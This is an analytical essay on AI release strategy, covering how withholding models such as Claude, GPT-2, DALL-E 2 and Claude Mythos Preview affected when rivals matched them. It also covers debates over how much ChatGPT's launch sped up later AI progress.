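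OpenAI's own rules were part of the reason. For a long time OpenAI barred developers from building most of the interesting kinds of chatbot with its models, as one reader objected when Altman's remark circulated online. Developers could still chat with the model in the Playground, OpenAI's page for trying things out, and Altman says that seeing them do so was part of what gave him the idea for ChatGPT. But a company could not easily have built a product for this while the rules were in force. This kind of restraint is easy to overlook because OpenAI released the model and restricted only what people could do with it.

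Ten months still overestimates the delay those rules caused. The model that developers could use for most of 2022 was not quite the one in ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that an earlier model in the series, davinci-002, had learned from examples written by people and from highly rated answers of its own, whereas davinci-003, which was new when ChatGPT appeared, used full RLHF. Schulman thought outsiders who could further train GPT-3.5 might have made something "decently close" to ChatGPT. They would have needed several rounds, with people correcting the model's answers each time, and he called the work non-trivial. A capable startup could have done it in 2022.

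TeamDay's *John Schulman* quotes Schulman as saying that, with full hindsight, a few people could have built something at the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If so, the main obstacle was that nobody yet knew what to build. Such knowledge spreads once somebody has it, which affects how much holding back a model could matter. But Schulman's estimate doesn't change when Google, OpenAI or Anthropic had a model ready to release, because no lab had that hindsight.

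### Thirteen days in November

OpenAI decided in mid-November 2022 to launch ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reproduces the earliest detailed account of the decision, a *New York Times* column that Kevin Roose published the following February. An executive told OpenAI's staff that they would release a free chatbot in two weeks. This confused some of them, because they had spent the year preparing GPT-4, which OpenAI planned to release in early 2023 with a few chatbots to demonstrate it. ChatGPT came out thirteen days after the announcement.

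Roose, citing three people with knowledge of OpenAI's inner workings, gave two reasons for the change of plan. Some executives feared that rival companies, which he didn't name, would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out. They also reasoned that releasing something built on an old model would bring in feedback for improving the new one.

Four people familiar with the matter described the rumours about Anthropic's chatbot, and the order Altman gave in response, for a Reuters story published in June 2026. They place the rumours in mid-November 2022 and say OpenAI had been considering a March 2023 launch, at the same time as GPT-4's. Some employees were building a "super-assistant" for that date while Schulman worked separately on his chat interface. One of the four recalled that Altman's two-week deadline came abruptly. The journalist Karen Hao reports the same sequence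 of events in her book on OpenAI, *Empire of AI*.

Nobody named in the story denied it. Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives, and Schulman did not respond to Reuters. But the people who have discussed the launch on the record give other reasons for it, and none mentions Anthropic.

- Brockman told Kahn that after the expert chatbots ran into trouble OpenAI put ChatGPT out almost as a "Hail Mary", a last desperate throw. In the Forbes passage that Willison quotes, the success of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, is a further reason.
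- Fedus and his colleague Christina Kim told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote. He and Altman both thought it important to get AI into people's hands early, while others wanted to wait for GPT-4 or for something more polished.
- Altman told Stratechery that he had come to fear the effect of releasing GPT-4 and a chat interface together, which would feel to newcomers like a machine passing for human. He wanted to split the shock in two. Since OpenAI then expected to launch GPT-4 in January, the chatbot had to come out before the holidays.

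OpenAI was also raising a large sum from investors at the time, and it told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence.

Most of these explanations can be true together, because they answer different questions. Brockman explains why OpenAI had a general chatbot rather than a legal or medical one. Schulman's and Altman's reasons explain why somebody wanted to release it without waiting for GPT-4. They explain the hurry less well. In an internal poll, most of OpenAI's employees guessed that ChatGPT would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users. The team nonetheless cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent two weeks testing the system for security problems, which nobody had done properly. Companies do not often do this for a demonstration that they expect so few people to try. Turley said that he would not have wanted to ship just before a holiday if he had known it would be a big deal.

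Altman's holiday deadline is a plausible rival explanation for the hurry. If GPT-4 was coming in January, late November was nearly the last convenient time to release ChatGPT. But his memory of the sequence is imprecise. He thought OpenAI had decided shortly after Thanksgiving, which fell on 24 November, whereas Roose, Reuters and The Verge all put the decision around the middle of the month. He was also speaking more than two years later, when the decision had come to look brilliant.

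The Reuters sources were looking back even further, and they spoke when both companies were preparing to go public. But anyone who knew what Altman had told his staff in November 2022 presumably worked at OpenAI then, and the story is hardly flattering to OpenAI. Roose's column also supports the account, since it appeared nine weeks after ChatGPT's launch, well before Anthropic became famous, and already included both the sudden order and the fear of rivals.

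The evidence that competition hurried OpenAI is therefore good. The evidence that Anthropic in particular did so is weaker, because it comes from Reuters and Hao, whose unnamed sources may overlap. Altman may also have already wanted to launch when he heard the rumour, which then gave him an argument against colleagues who didn't. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled on OpenAI's podcast that there was still "a real decision the night before" about whether to go ahead.

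### One holdback, two signs

If the Reuters story is right, Anthropic's restraint either delayed the arrival of chatbots or sped it up, depending on what one compares with ChatGPT's actual release date of 30 November 2022.

The first comparison is with a world in which Anthropic released Claude when it was ready. If it was ready at the start of September, holding it back delayed the public's access to a chatbot by 90 days, which is the gain Amodei had in mind.

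The second comparison is with a world in which Anthropic never built a chatbot. In that world, Altman hears no rumour in November, and OpenAI launches its assistant with GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT actually appeared. By building Claude, even without releasing it, Anthropic brought OpenAI's launch forward by about three and a half months.

The sign changes because what happened lies between the two alternatives. Putting the dates in a row makes this plainer:

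| What Anthropic does | What OpenAI hears | Public arrival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Builds Claude and releases it | Everything | 1 September 2022 |
| Builds Claude and holds it back (the actual case) | A rumour | 30 November 2022 |
| Builds Claude and keeps it perfectly secret | Nothing | 14 March 2023 |
| Builds no chatbot | Nothing | 14 March 2023 |

Given these dates, building and releasing Claude would have brought chatbots forward by 194 days compared with never building it. Holding it back cancelled 90 of those days, but the rumour still brought chatbots forward by the other 104. Had Anthropic kept the secret, holding Claude back would have cancelled all 194 days, and chatbots would have arrived on the same date as if Claude had never been built.

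The 90 days reflect Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude, and the 104 days reflect its earlier decision to train it. Anthropic argued that safety research needed such models, so a fair assessment has to weigh that research against the 104 days. Amodei's claim that the world gained a few months applies only to the decision to withhold Claude. It would be wrong as a description of Anthropic's overall effect on timing, which, if Reuters is right, was to speed things up.

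### How firm the three months are

The first figure depends most obviously on when Claude was ready for release. If Anthropic could have released the model on 1 June, as soon as it had finished training, the delay grows to six months. Counting Amodei's "roughly six months" back from mid-March shortens it to 77 days. If the model was not usable until December, there was no delay, but nothing Anthropic has said suggests this.

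A harder problem is that a September release of Claude might not have been a public launch like ChatGPT's. Anthropic was a small startup, and Reuters describes it as a company that long focused on business customers, so it might have offered Claude only to a few firms through an API. OpenAI had long offered its own models in much the same way, and Altman told Stratechery that the only real business outsiders had built on GPT-3 was writing advertising copy.

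Cost might have forced Anthropic in that direction. Altman put the computing cost of an average ChatGPT conversation at "single-digit cents", which Roose estimated probably came to millions of dollars a week. OpenAI had Microsoft's backing and, according to documents seen by Kahn, expected to spend about $416 million on computing and data in 2022. Its servers still kept failing. Altman has said that using a weaker model helped, because a chatbot running GPT-4 would have drawn even more users, and OpenAI could not have served them. Anthropic might not have been able to keep a free Claude running for an audience the size of ChatGPT's.

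A public chatbot wasn't guaranteed to succeed, either. Meta had released BlenderBot months before ChatGPT, and it flopped. Meta also released a science model, Galactica, but withdrew it after three days, just as OpenAI was deciding what to do.

But ChatGPT succeeded after a modest launch. OpenAI announced it with a blog post and a tweet from Altman, and called it a low-key research preview. In the Lenny's Podcast episode *Nick Turley*, Turley says that it was supposed to be a hackathon code base, meaning software thrown together in a few days, and that OpenAI nearly named it "Chat with GPT-3.5" because nobody expected a successful product. It passed a million users within five days. If the people who built ChatGPT underestimated its audience by a factor of 20 or more, we shouldn't be confident that Claude would have found no audience.

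Claude's reception may not have mattered much. If a rumour about Claude was enough to make OpenAI ship in two weeks, then releasing Claude, even just to business customers, would surely have been enough too. OpenAI had its own chatbot by then. It would have had less time to polish it, but Kim told The Verge that much of the system had already been built when the November sprint began, and Schulman's team had been working on it since early in the year. A quiet release of Claude at the start of September might well have led OpenAI to release ChatGPT by the end of that month, giving the public a chatbot two months early even if nobody used Claude.

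That argument depends on the Reuters story being accurate. If OpenAI paid little attention to Anthropic, the length of the delay depends entirely on whether Claude could have become a popular product by itself, and it could be anywhere from zero to three months.

### How firm the three and a half months are

The second figure is weaker because it is right only if the rumour was decisive and March is the correct alternative date.

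March is doubtful because OpenAI had only considered it. Altman recalls that in November the company still expected to launch GPT-4 in January. A chatbot released at the end of January would have come 62 days after ChatGPT's actual launch, which cuts the acceleration to two months. Roose's "early 2023" fits either month. But the acceleration depends on when OpenAI would actually have launched, and GPT-4 did not come out until 14 March. It may not have been ready sooner. Microsoft put the model into its search engine, Bing, in February, and Bing's chatbot became notorious for quarrelling with users, which suggests that a January launch would have been rough. ChatGPT itself may also have caused the delay. Altman describes the months after its launch as a frantic effort to build a company around the product, which took people away from finishing GPT-4. If that explains the delay, the January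 date might have held without ChatGPT.

Bing's chatbot reached the public 69 days after ChatGPT. If Microsoft had kept to that date, a capable chatbot would have arrived in early February even without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's success probably made Microsoft move faster, so early February is more likely the earliest plausible date than a good estimate.

The simplest way to account for doubt about whether the rumour was decisive is to multiply the estimated acceleration by the probability that it was. At even odds, the expected acceleration is 52 days if OpenAI would otherwise have launched in March, and 31 days if it would have launched at the end of January. In 2023 a LessWrong commenter gave a 30% chance to the theory that a glimpse of Claude prompted ChatGPT's release, which implies an acceleration of about a month if the alternative was March. Reporting by Reuters and Hao has since made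 the theory more likely than that, but Altman and Schulman had their own reasons for an early launch. OpenAI was also already nervous about competitors and might have reacted to a different one a few weeks later, since Google's DeepMind had published its Sparrow paper in September and Character.AI was already open.

What would have happened without Claude is also less clear than the table suggests. If Anthropic's founders had never left OpenAI, some of the people who made GPT-3 would have spent 2021 and 2022 there. OpenAI might have moved faster with them, or more cautiously. Amodei says they left because they did not think OpenAI's leaders took safety seriously enough, so they had presumably tried to slow some things down and failed.

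Under the second baseline, the wait would not have been long. According to Business Today (2023), Altman told an audience in Toronto in May 2023 that OpenAI had expected wide public attention to come with GPT-4, several months after ChatGPT. The company meant to release a chatbot to the public, and in November 2022 it had only to decide whether to do so before or after Christmas.

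## How quickly other withheld models were matched

No one can know what would have happened if Claude or LaMDA had been on sale in 2022. But labs have withheld other models, and for several of them there is a record of when outsiders could first use something comparable. The time between a model's announcement and that date indicates how long withholding a model can keep an ability from the public when others are able to build it.

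### GPT-2 and its imitators

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the process, says the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and flood social media with abuse.

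Students caught up well before November. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 that spring, though he had never worked with a transformer before. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. Google covered the expensive part by lending him a machine more powerful than OpenAI's for about a week. He planned to publish the model on 1 July but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His model may not have been as good as the original. In an *Addendum*, Leahy admitted that he had let training and test data mix and had made other beginner's mistakes in measuring its quality.

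Two master's students at Brown University did publish their full-size replica, in August 2019. Google again supplied the computing time, which *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) valued at about $50,000. Neither student had any experience with language modelling. They adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and their replica predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the test datasets.

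Six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the public could use a model like the full version, so OpenAI's last few months of waiting delayed only the release of its own model.

Others caught up with GPT-2 in less than six months. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it, and none had released a full-size version. The software company Hugging Face, the startup AI21 Labs and the makers of Grover had followed OpenAI's example and were withholding their own larger models. This arrangement was informal and could not bind anyone who disagreed. Gokaslan and Cohen did disagree, because they thought that too many people could already replicate GPT-2 for secrecy to help, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.

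The holdback did not visibly slow progress at the frontier. By August, the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the model OpenAI was withholding. OpenAI kept to its schedule even after other developers had released larger models, because it wanted to give the field a complete trial of a staged release.

OpenAI used the nine months for research. It shared the model with four outside organisations, one of which, Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. So from August to November, the model OpenAI was still withholding scored about 0.2 points higher than the largest one it had released. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered that rate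 too low for the detector to be used alone.

Solaiman and colleagues watched public forums for signs of misuse. They found some discussion, which they attributed to press coverage of GPT-2, but the people involved showed little technical skill and their interest had declined by mid-May. OpenAI therefore gained mostly knowledge from the delay, including that the danger was less immediate than it had feared. The delay could not have protected much against a determined group, because others could reproduce the model, as OpenAI had admitted at the outset. Solaiman and colleagues also had trouble finding out how far other replication efforts had got, so OpenAI did not know how soon others would have a similar model.

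GPT-3 took much longer to match. OpenAI opened it to invited developers in June 2020 and kept a waiting list until November 2021. The first comparable model open to anyone who signed up was Jurassic-1, which AI21 Labs released in August 2021, fourteen months after GPT-3. Nobody could download a model of that size until July 2022, when an international research project released BLOOM. Other labs knew what to do because OpenAI had published a long paper on GPT-3, but training a network that large cost millions of dollars, and students could not borrow that much computing time.

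### Image generators in 2022

On 6 April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and put most would-be users on a waiting list. Google described a similar system, Imagen, on 23 May and another, Parti, on 22 June. Google released neither because of possible misuse and the offensive and stereotyped material in the training data.

Two much smaller companies then opened image generators to everyone. Midjourney, an independent lab in San Francisco, began an open test on 12 July through the chat service Discord. Stability AI, a London startup, released Stable Diffusion on 22 August with its weights, the learned numbers people need to run the model on their own computers. University researchers in Munich and the startup Runway had helped develop Stable Diffusion. Stability's chief executive put the computing cost at about $600,000.

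Stability had planned to offer a version on its own servers before it released the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted version opened. Stability was about to publish them, so the leak cannot have changed the date by much. But a company that meant to wait a year would have lost control of its weights just as quickly.

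The public therefore got its first rough equivalent of DALL-E 2 after 97 days, and one it could download after 138. The downloadable model, Stable Diffusion, followed Google's Imagen by three months and Parti by two. How well it matched them depends on what people wanted. It handled long descriptions less well than Google's systems and was bad at lettering. In Google's own comparison, people had preferred Imagen's pictures even to DALL-E 2's. But people could modify Stable Diffusion and run it without permission, which none of the withheld systems allowed.

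These intervals are short partly because the small companies were building on work that predated the announcements. The Munich researchers had published the method behind Stable Diffusion in December 2021, four months before anyone outside OpenAI saw DALL-E 2. To interpret text, Stable Diffusion used a component that OpenAI had already released. OpenAI's decision to withhold DALL-E 2 in April 2022 came too late to slow the project, because the researchers already had the method and components.

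OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 on 28 September, 37 days after Stable Diffusion came out. By then DALL-E 2 had more than 1.5 million users, and OpenAI said their use had helped it improve its safety filters. That may be true, but the timing resembles Google's after ChatGPT came out, when a rival's release made waiting less attractive.

### Chatbots that anyone could use and few did

Chatbots are harder to judge, because some that companies released in 2022 had little effect. Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August. It was as large as GPT-3 and could search the web. Journalists soon got it to insult Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and to repeat false claims about the 2020 election. Most people then lost interest. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later said people had found it boring because Meta had been too careful about what the chatbot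 could discuss.

Meta released Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, on 15 November. It was supposed to summarise research and write encyclopedia articles, but users found that it also wrote nonsense that sounded authoritative, with invented references. Meta took the public demonstration down on 17 November.

BlenderBot 3 was large and accessible enough to catch on, but Meta had trained it mainly to make conversation, whereas OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to carry out requests. Galactica's failure had more to do with how Meta presented it. Both Galactica and ChatGPT invented references, but OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a research preview that might be wrong, while Meta offered Galactica as a tool for scientists, who were the most likely to check.

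A release therefore ends the delay caused by withholding a model only if people find the released model useful. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude that autumn plainly caused some delay even though BlenderBot 3 was already public, so BlenderBot 3 should not count as the public arrival of chatbots. Like Character.AI, BlenderBot 3 is a reason to doubt that releasing LaMDA early would have had ChatGPT's effect. Withholding a dull chatbot delays very little, even if a rival would need years to copy it.

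### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not intend to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave access to eleven large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had an equally capable model.

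Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months, according to SC Magazine UK.

The first rival to Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared in less than a month. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found the model to be a step up from earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also came out in April, and AISI found that both models substantially exceeded its earlier trend for cyber capabilities. By 7 May, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) was describing GPT-5.5 as nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. A month is too short for OpenAI to have trained GPT-5.5 in response to Anthropic's announcement. The two labs had been working in parallel, so the interval measures Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

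OpenAI did not make the ability freely available with GPT-5.5, however. It kept safeguards on the ordinary version and offered a more permissive one only to vetted defenders. Anthropic did something similar. According to the unofficial site mythos.one, Anthropic released two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Fable 5 passed risky requests to a weaker model, and only trusted partners could use Mythos 5 with some of its safeguards lifted. The public got most of the general ability within about two months, while both companies kept restricting the dangerous part.

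Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the better test for dangerous capabilities, because users can remove their safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that the gap did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

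Several open-weight models have approached Mythos Preview since then, though how close they came depends on the test. One test is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulations of this kind. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic's announcement, and Moonshot planned to release the weights within another eleven days. It completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the American government's testing centre, found that Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. On a second test, of developing attacks from known flaws, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious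 outcome in any of 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20.

GLM-5.3, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, unveiled in mid-August, came closer. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reports that it beat Mythos 5 at identifying flaws on the published test CyberGym but trailed it on other security tests. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judged that it had reached Mythos Preview's level "by all measures". Its weights had by then been public for over a month, which puts the match at about five months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that, on a combined index from the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 only matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That means models from January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, so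 five months is the low estimate for a full match.

An even lower estimate is that matching Claude Mythos took no time at all. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the analyses Anthropic had showcased. This is weak evidence of a match, because analysing a known flaw is much easier than finding one among millions of lines of code.

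#### What defenders did with the time

On 22 May, about six weeks into the holdback, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Repairs to open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, went more slowly. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them (14%). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. It was still early in the usual 90-day repair period, and Anthropic thought its count missed some unannounced fixes. Even so, a few months' head start is worth much less if most of the flaws remain when it ends.

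Lambert doubted that the head start mattered much. Earlier in October 2026, he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had been released in April, because GLM-5.3 had by then been available for over a month without much visible harm. Later that month, software makers disclosed so many critical flaws that people spoke of a "Black October". Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

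His comparison leaves out the roughly five months that defenders had spent repairing software with Mythos Preview and similar models before GLM-5.3 came out. Attackers with the same ability in April would have found those flaws unrepaired. A quiet September would therefore be expected whether the danger had been exaggerated or the holdback had worked. The repairs were incomplete, because Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on Firefox after all of Mozilla's fixes.

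In 2022, Anthropic wanted to avoid starting a race, so a delay was useful only while other companies also had no popular chatbot. Its aim with Mythos Preview was different. A delay of a few months could do lasting good even if every rival then caught up, provided defenders used the time.

### The lags side by side

The lags below run from each announcement to the date when anyone could use a rival's model.

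| Withheld model | Announced | Rival open to anyone | Lag | Who built the rival, and at what cost | How close a match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, full size | February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | Two master's students; about $50,000 of computing | Close |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | Jurassic-1, August 2021 | 14 months | AI21 Labs; not published | Close |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Midjourney, July 2022 | 3 months | A small independent lab; not published | Rough |
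| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4.5 months | Stability AI and partners; about $600,000 of computing | Rough, but downloadable |
| Imagen | May 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 3 months | As above | Weaker |
| Parti | June 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 2 months | As above | Weaker |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Under 1 month | OpenAI; not published | Nearly equal, with safeguards |
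| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | GLM-5.3, by about September 2026 | 5 months or more | Z.ai; not published | Disputed, but downloadable |

The table's eight rows make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they cover only six withheld models and Stable Diffusion accounts for three of the lags. Each lag also starts when a lab announced its model, but labs often have a working model for months before that, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, so the public may have waited longer than the table suggests.

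The lags in the table are probably biased downwards, because famous models are more likely to be remembered and also attract more imitators. GPT-2 and DALL-E 2 both caused a stir when they were announced, and Gokaslan and Cohen built their replica of GPT-2 because OpenAI was withholding the original. Far fewer people tried to copy Meena or LaMDA, and a model that a lab never mentioned could not appear in the table. The 18 months between Google's first demonstration of LaMDA and the launch of ChatGPT are longer than any lag here, but that may only be because rivals did not yet think a chatbot was worth racing to build.

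Most of the imitators also drew on published work. Leahy and the Brown students followed OpenAI's paper, and Stability used a published method. Labs planning to build chatbots in 2022 could do the same, because OpenAI had described how it trained models to follow instructions and Google had described LaMDA. With the method public and several well-funded labs at work, a lag of a few months would have been normal, though the GPT-3 case suggests allowing for about a year.

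Keeping the methods secret would not necessarily have delayed a matching model. Anthropic did not publish how it built Mythos Preview, yet OpenAI nearly matched it within a month because it had already been building a similar model.

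## Whether the date of ChatGPT changed the pace of later progress

GPT-4 had already finished training when ChatGPT launched, so the launch date could affect frontier progress only through the models that labs began afterwards. It would have done so mostly by changing funders' expectations.

### From a popular product to a stronger model

ChatGPT let investors try a language model themselves, when few could have judged one from a research paper. *Anchoring AI Capabilities in Market Valuations* (2025) describes an "anchoring effect", in which one prominent event sets expectations that investors then apply broadly. After ChatGPT, they expected rapid growth from almost any company associated with AI, often with little regard for its finances. Executives also revised their beliefs, and Google's "code red" was one result.

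Investors can move money within weeks of changing their minds, but hiring takes longer. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) examines an index of AI hiring in 27 countries. The median was negative from 2021 to 2023, including the whole first year after ChatGPT, and rose only in 2024, from -4.32 to 6.80. The paper also provides weak evidence that hiring follows investment. Countries with more venture capital in one year tended to have a higher index the next, but this relationship disappeared without adjustments for country and year.

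Much of the money buys computing power, which also takes time to set up. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. A lab that already has the chips must still train, post-train and test the model. For GPT-4, post-training and testing took OpenAI about seven months after the main training run ended. Money that investors committed in January 2023 could therefore hardly have affected a frontier model released before 2024.

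Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an August 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the growing amount of money entering the field was the biggest cause of acceleration. He agreed that the best models of the day had cost about $100 million each, and expected spending on the largest ones to rise about 100-fold.

He also called ChatGPT a "starting gun" for Chinese companies, which were now trying hard to catch up. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) reports that people in China were using ChatGPT within weeks, through foreign accounts and proxy connections, and that Baidu and Alibaba quickly released close substitutes. More companies were now trying to build strong models, which can speed up progress even if no single company spends more than it had planned.

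### The exchange between Christiano and Habryka

The most explicit attempt to quantify these effects was in an online comment thread two months after ChatGPT's launch. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and left at the start of 2021, defended that work in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He was responding partly to the charge that it had made AI more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous systems. He replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

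Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. His best guess was that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research, because it started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

Habryka also argued that nobody else had been about to do the same thing. He wrote that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other lab focused on capabilities had its own system for RLHF except Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He was wrong on both points. OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to developers in June 2020, so the gap was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. But DeepMind had described Sparrow, which it trained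 with RLHF, four months before he wrote, and that weakens it.

Christiano disagreed about why ChatGPT became popular. He thought it was because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users and made it easy to try, and because the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He said it was reasonable to consider the launch "a really destructive decision by OpenAI", but not to assume it caused $10 billion of spending that would otherwise never have happened. He thought people would have realized what models could do anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

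Christiano also thought that Habryka's way of assigning credit would add up to too much. The existence of OpenAI, Google's leadership, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the effectiveness of transformers had all affected investment in AI, and crediting each of them as generously would account for more investment than there was. Another commenter pointed out that such a total isn't always a mistake. If neither of two co-founders would have started a company without the other, each is responsible for the whole company, and their separate effects add up to twice its value. The same problem arises when labs hold back at the same time. Christiano later offered a statistical defence of Habryka's figure. If AI investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because variances add up rather than the shifts themselves.

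Christiano asked how much investment in AI there would be in 2023 and how much it might vary. Habryka estimated a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that the total could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on which products took off. That half would be $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of it. He considered this a plausible share for ChatGPT because it was by far the biggest AI product in years.

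The definition was broader than Christiano had realised, and this settled much of the argument. He was probably happy to accept that ChatGPT had increased AI investment by $10 billion out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, or 2% to 5%. He guessed that such an increase would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated a slowdown of one to four weeks "if you just hadn't done the ChatGPT release".

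Habryka thought the effect was larger because much of the money would be aimed directly at AGI. He had long guessed, with "huge uncertainty", that a dollar spent on AI applications brought AGI closer by a tenth as much as a dollar spent on trying to build it. He therefore gave the investment prompted by ChatGPT three to five times the weight of ordinary AI investment. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made an enormous difference to the race between companies, and estimated the effect at 8 to 16 weeks.

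A few days later he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%, after Reuters reported that its user base had grown faster than any earlier consumer product's. Neither man had data on what investors would do in 2023, and GPT-4 had not yet been released.

### Which assumptions make the difference

By the end of the exchange the two estimates shared most of their inputs.

| Input | Christiano | Habryka |
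| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | $10 billion, on Habryka's broad definition | $10 billion, before the later increase |
| Total AI investment in 2023 | Habryka's figure | $200 billion to $500 billion |
| Increase in investment | 2% to 5% | 2% to 5% |
| Extra weight for money aimed at AGI | None stated | 3 to 5 times |
| Race between Google and Microsoft | Investors and companies would have woken up by GPT-4 | Small chance of a very large effect |
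| AGI sooner by | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

Christiano did not show how he turned 2% to 5% into one or two weeks, but a simple calculation gives nearly the same result. Suppose that spending grows by a factor *g* every year and that some event raises it permanently by a fraction *x*. Spending then reaches every later level sooner, by

time gained = ln(1 + *x*) / ln(*g*) years.

Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models has been rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate (*g* = 3.5), a 2% to 5% increase in spending gains 0.8 to 2.0 weeks. If spending grew by only 50% a year, the same increase would gain 2.5 to 6 weeks. Extra spending therefore gains less time when spending is already growing very fast.

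Habryka's weighting turns the 2% to 5% into 6% to 25%, which the same formula converts to a gain of two to nine weeks. The remaining six weeks or so of his estimate must come from the race between companies. He was therefore assuming that the money was unusually well targeted and that Google and Microsoft might otherwise have behaved quite differently. The disputed $10 billion doesn't explain any of the gap between his estimate and Christiano's, since Christiano eventually accepted that figure.

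One commenter thought the investment totals were badly inflated. If four big technology companies each spent $50 billion on AI, with $2 of capital for every $1 of salary and an average salary of $300,000, each would have about 55,000 people working on it. Each company had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees in total, and $50 billion was more than most of them made in annual profit. The commenter guessed that the major companies would together spend about $50 billion.

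That objection matters less than it seems to. If Habryka is right that ChatGPT accounted for 8% to 20% of the product-dependent quarter of investment, the increase is 2% to 5% of the total, whatever the total is. A lower total would only reduce the $10 billion estimate. But if the $10 billion is right and the total is too high, the effect is larger. With $50 billion from the big companies and Habryka's $100 billion from new ones, $10 billion is nearly 7% of the total, and the gain is a little under three weeks.

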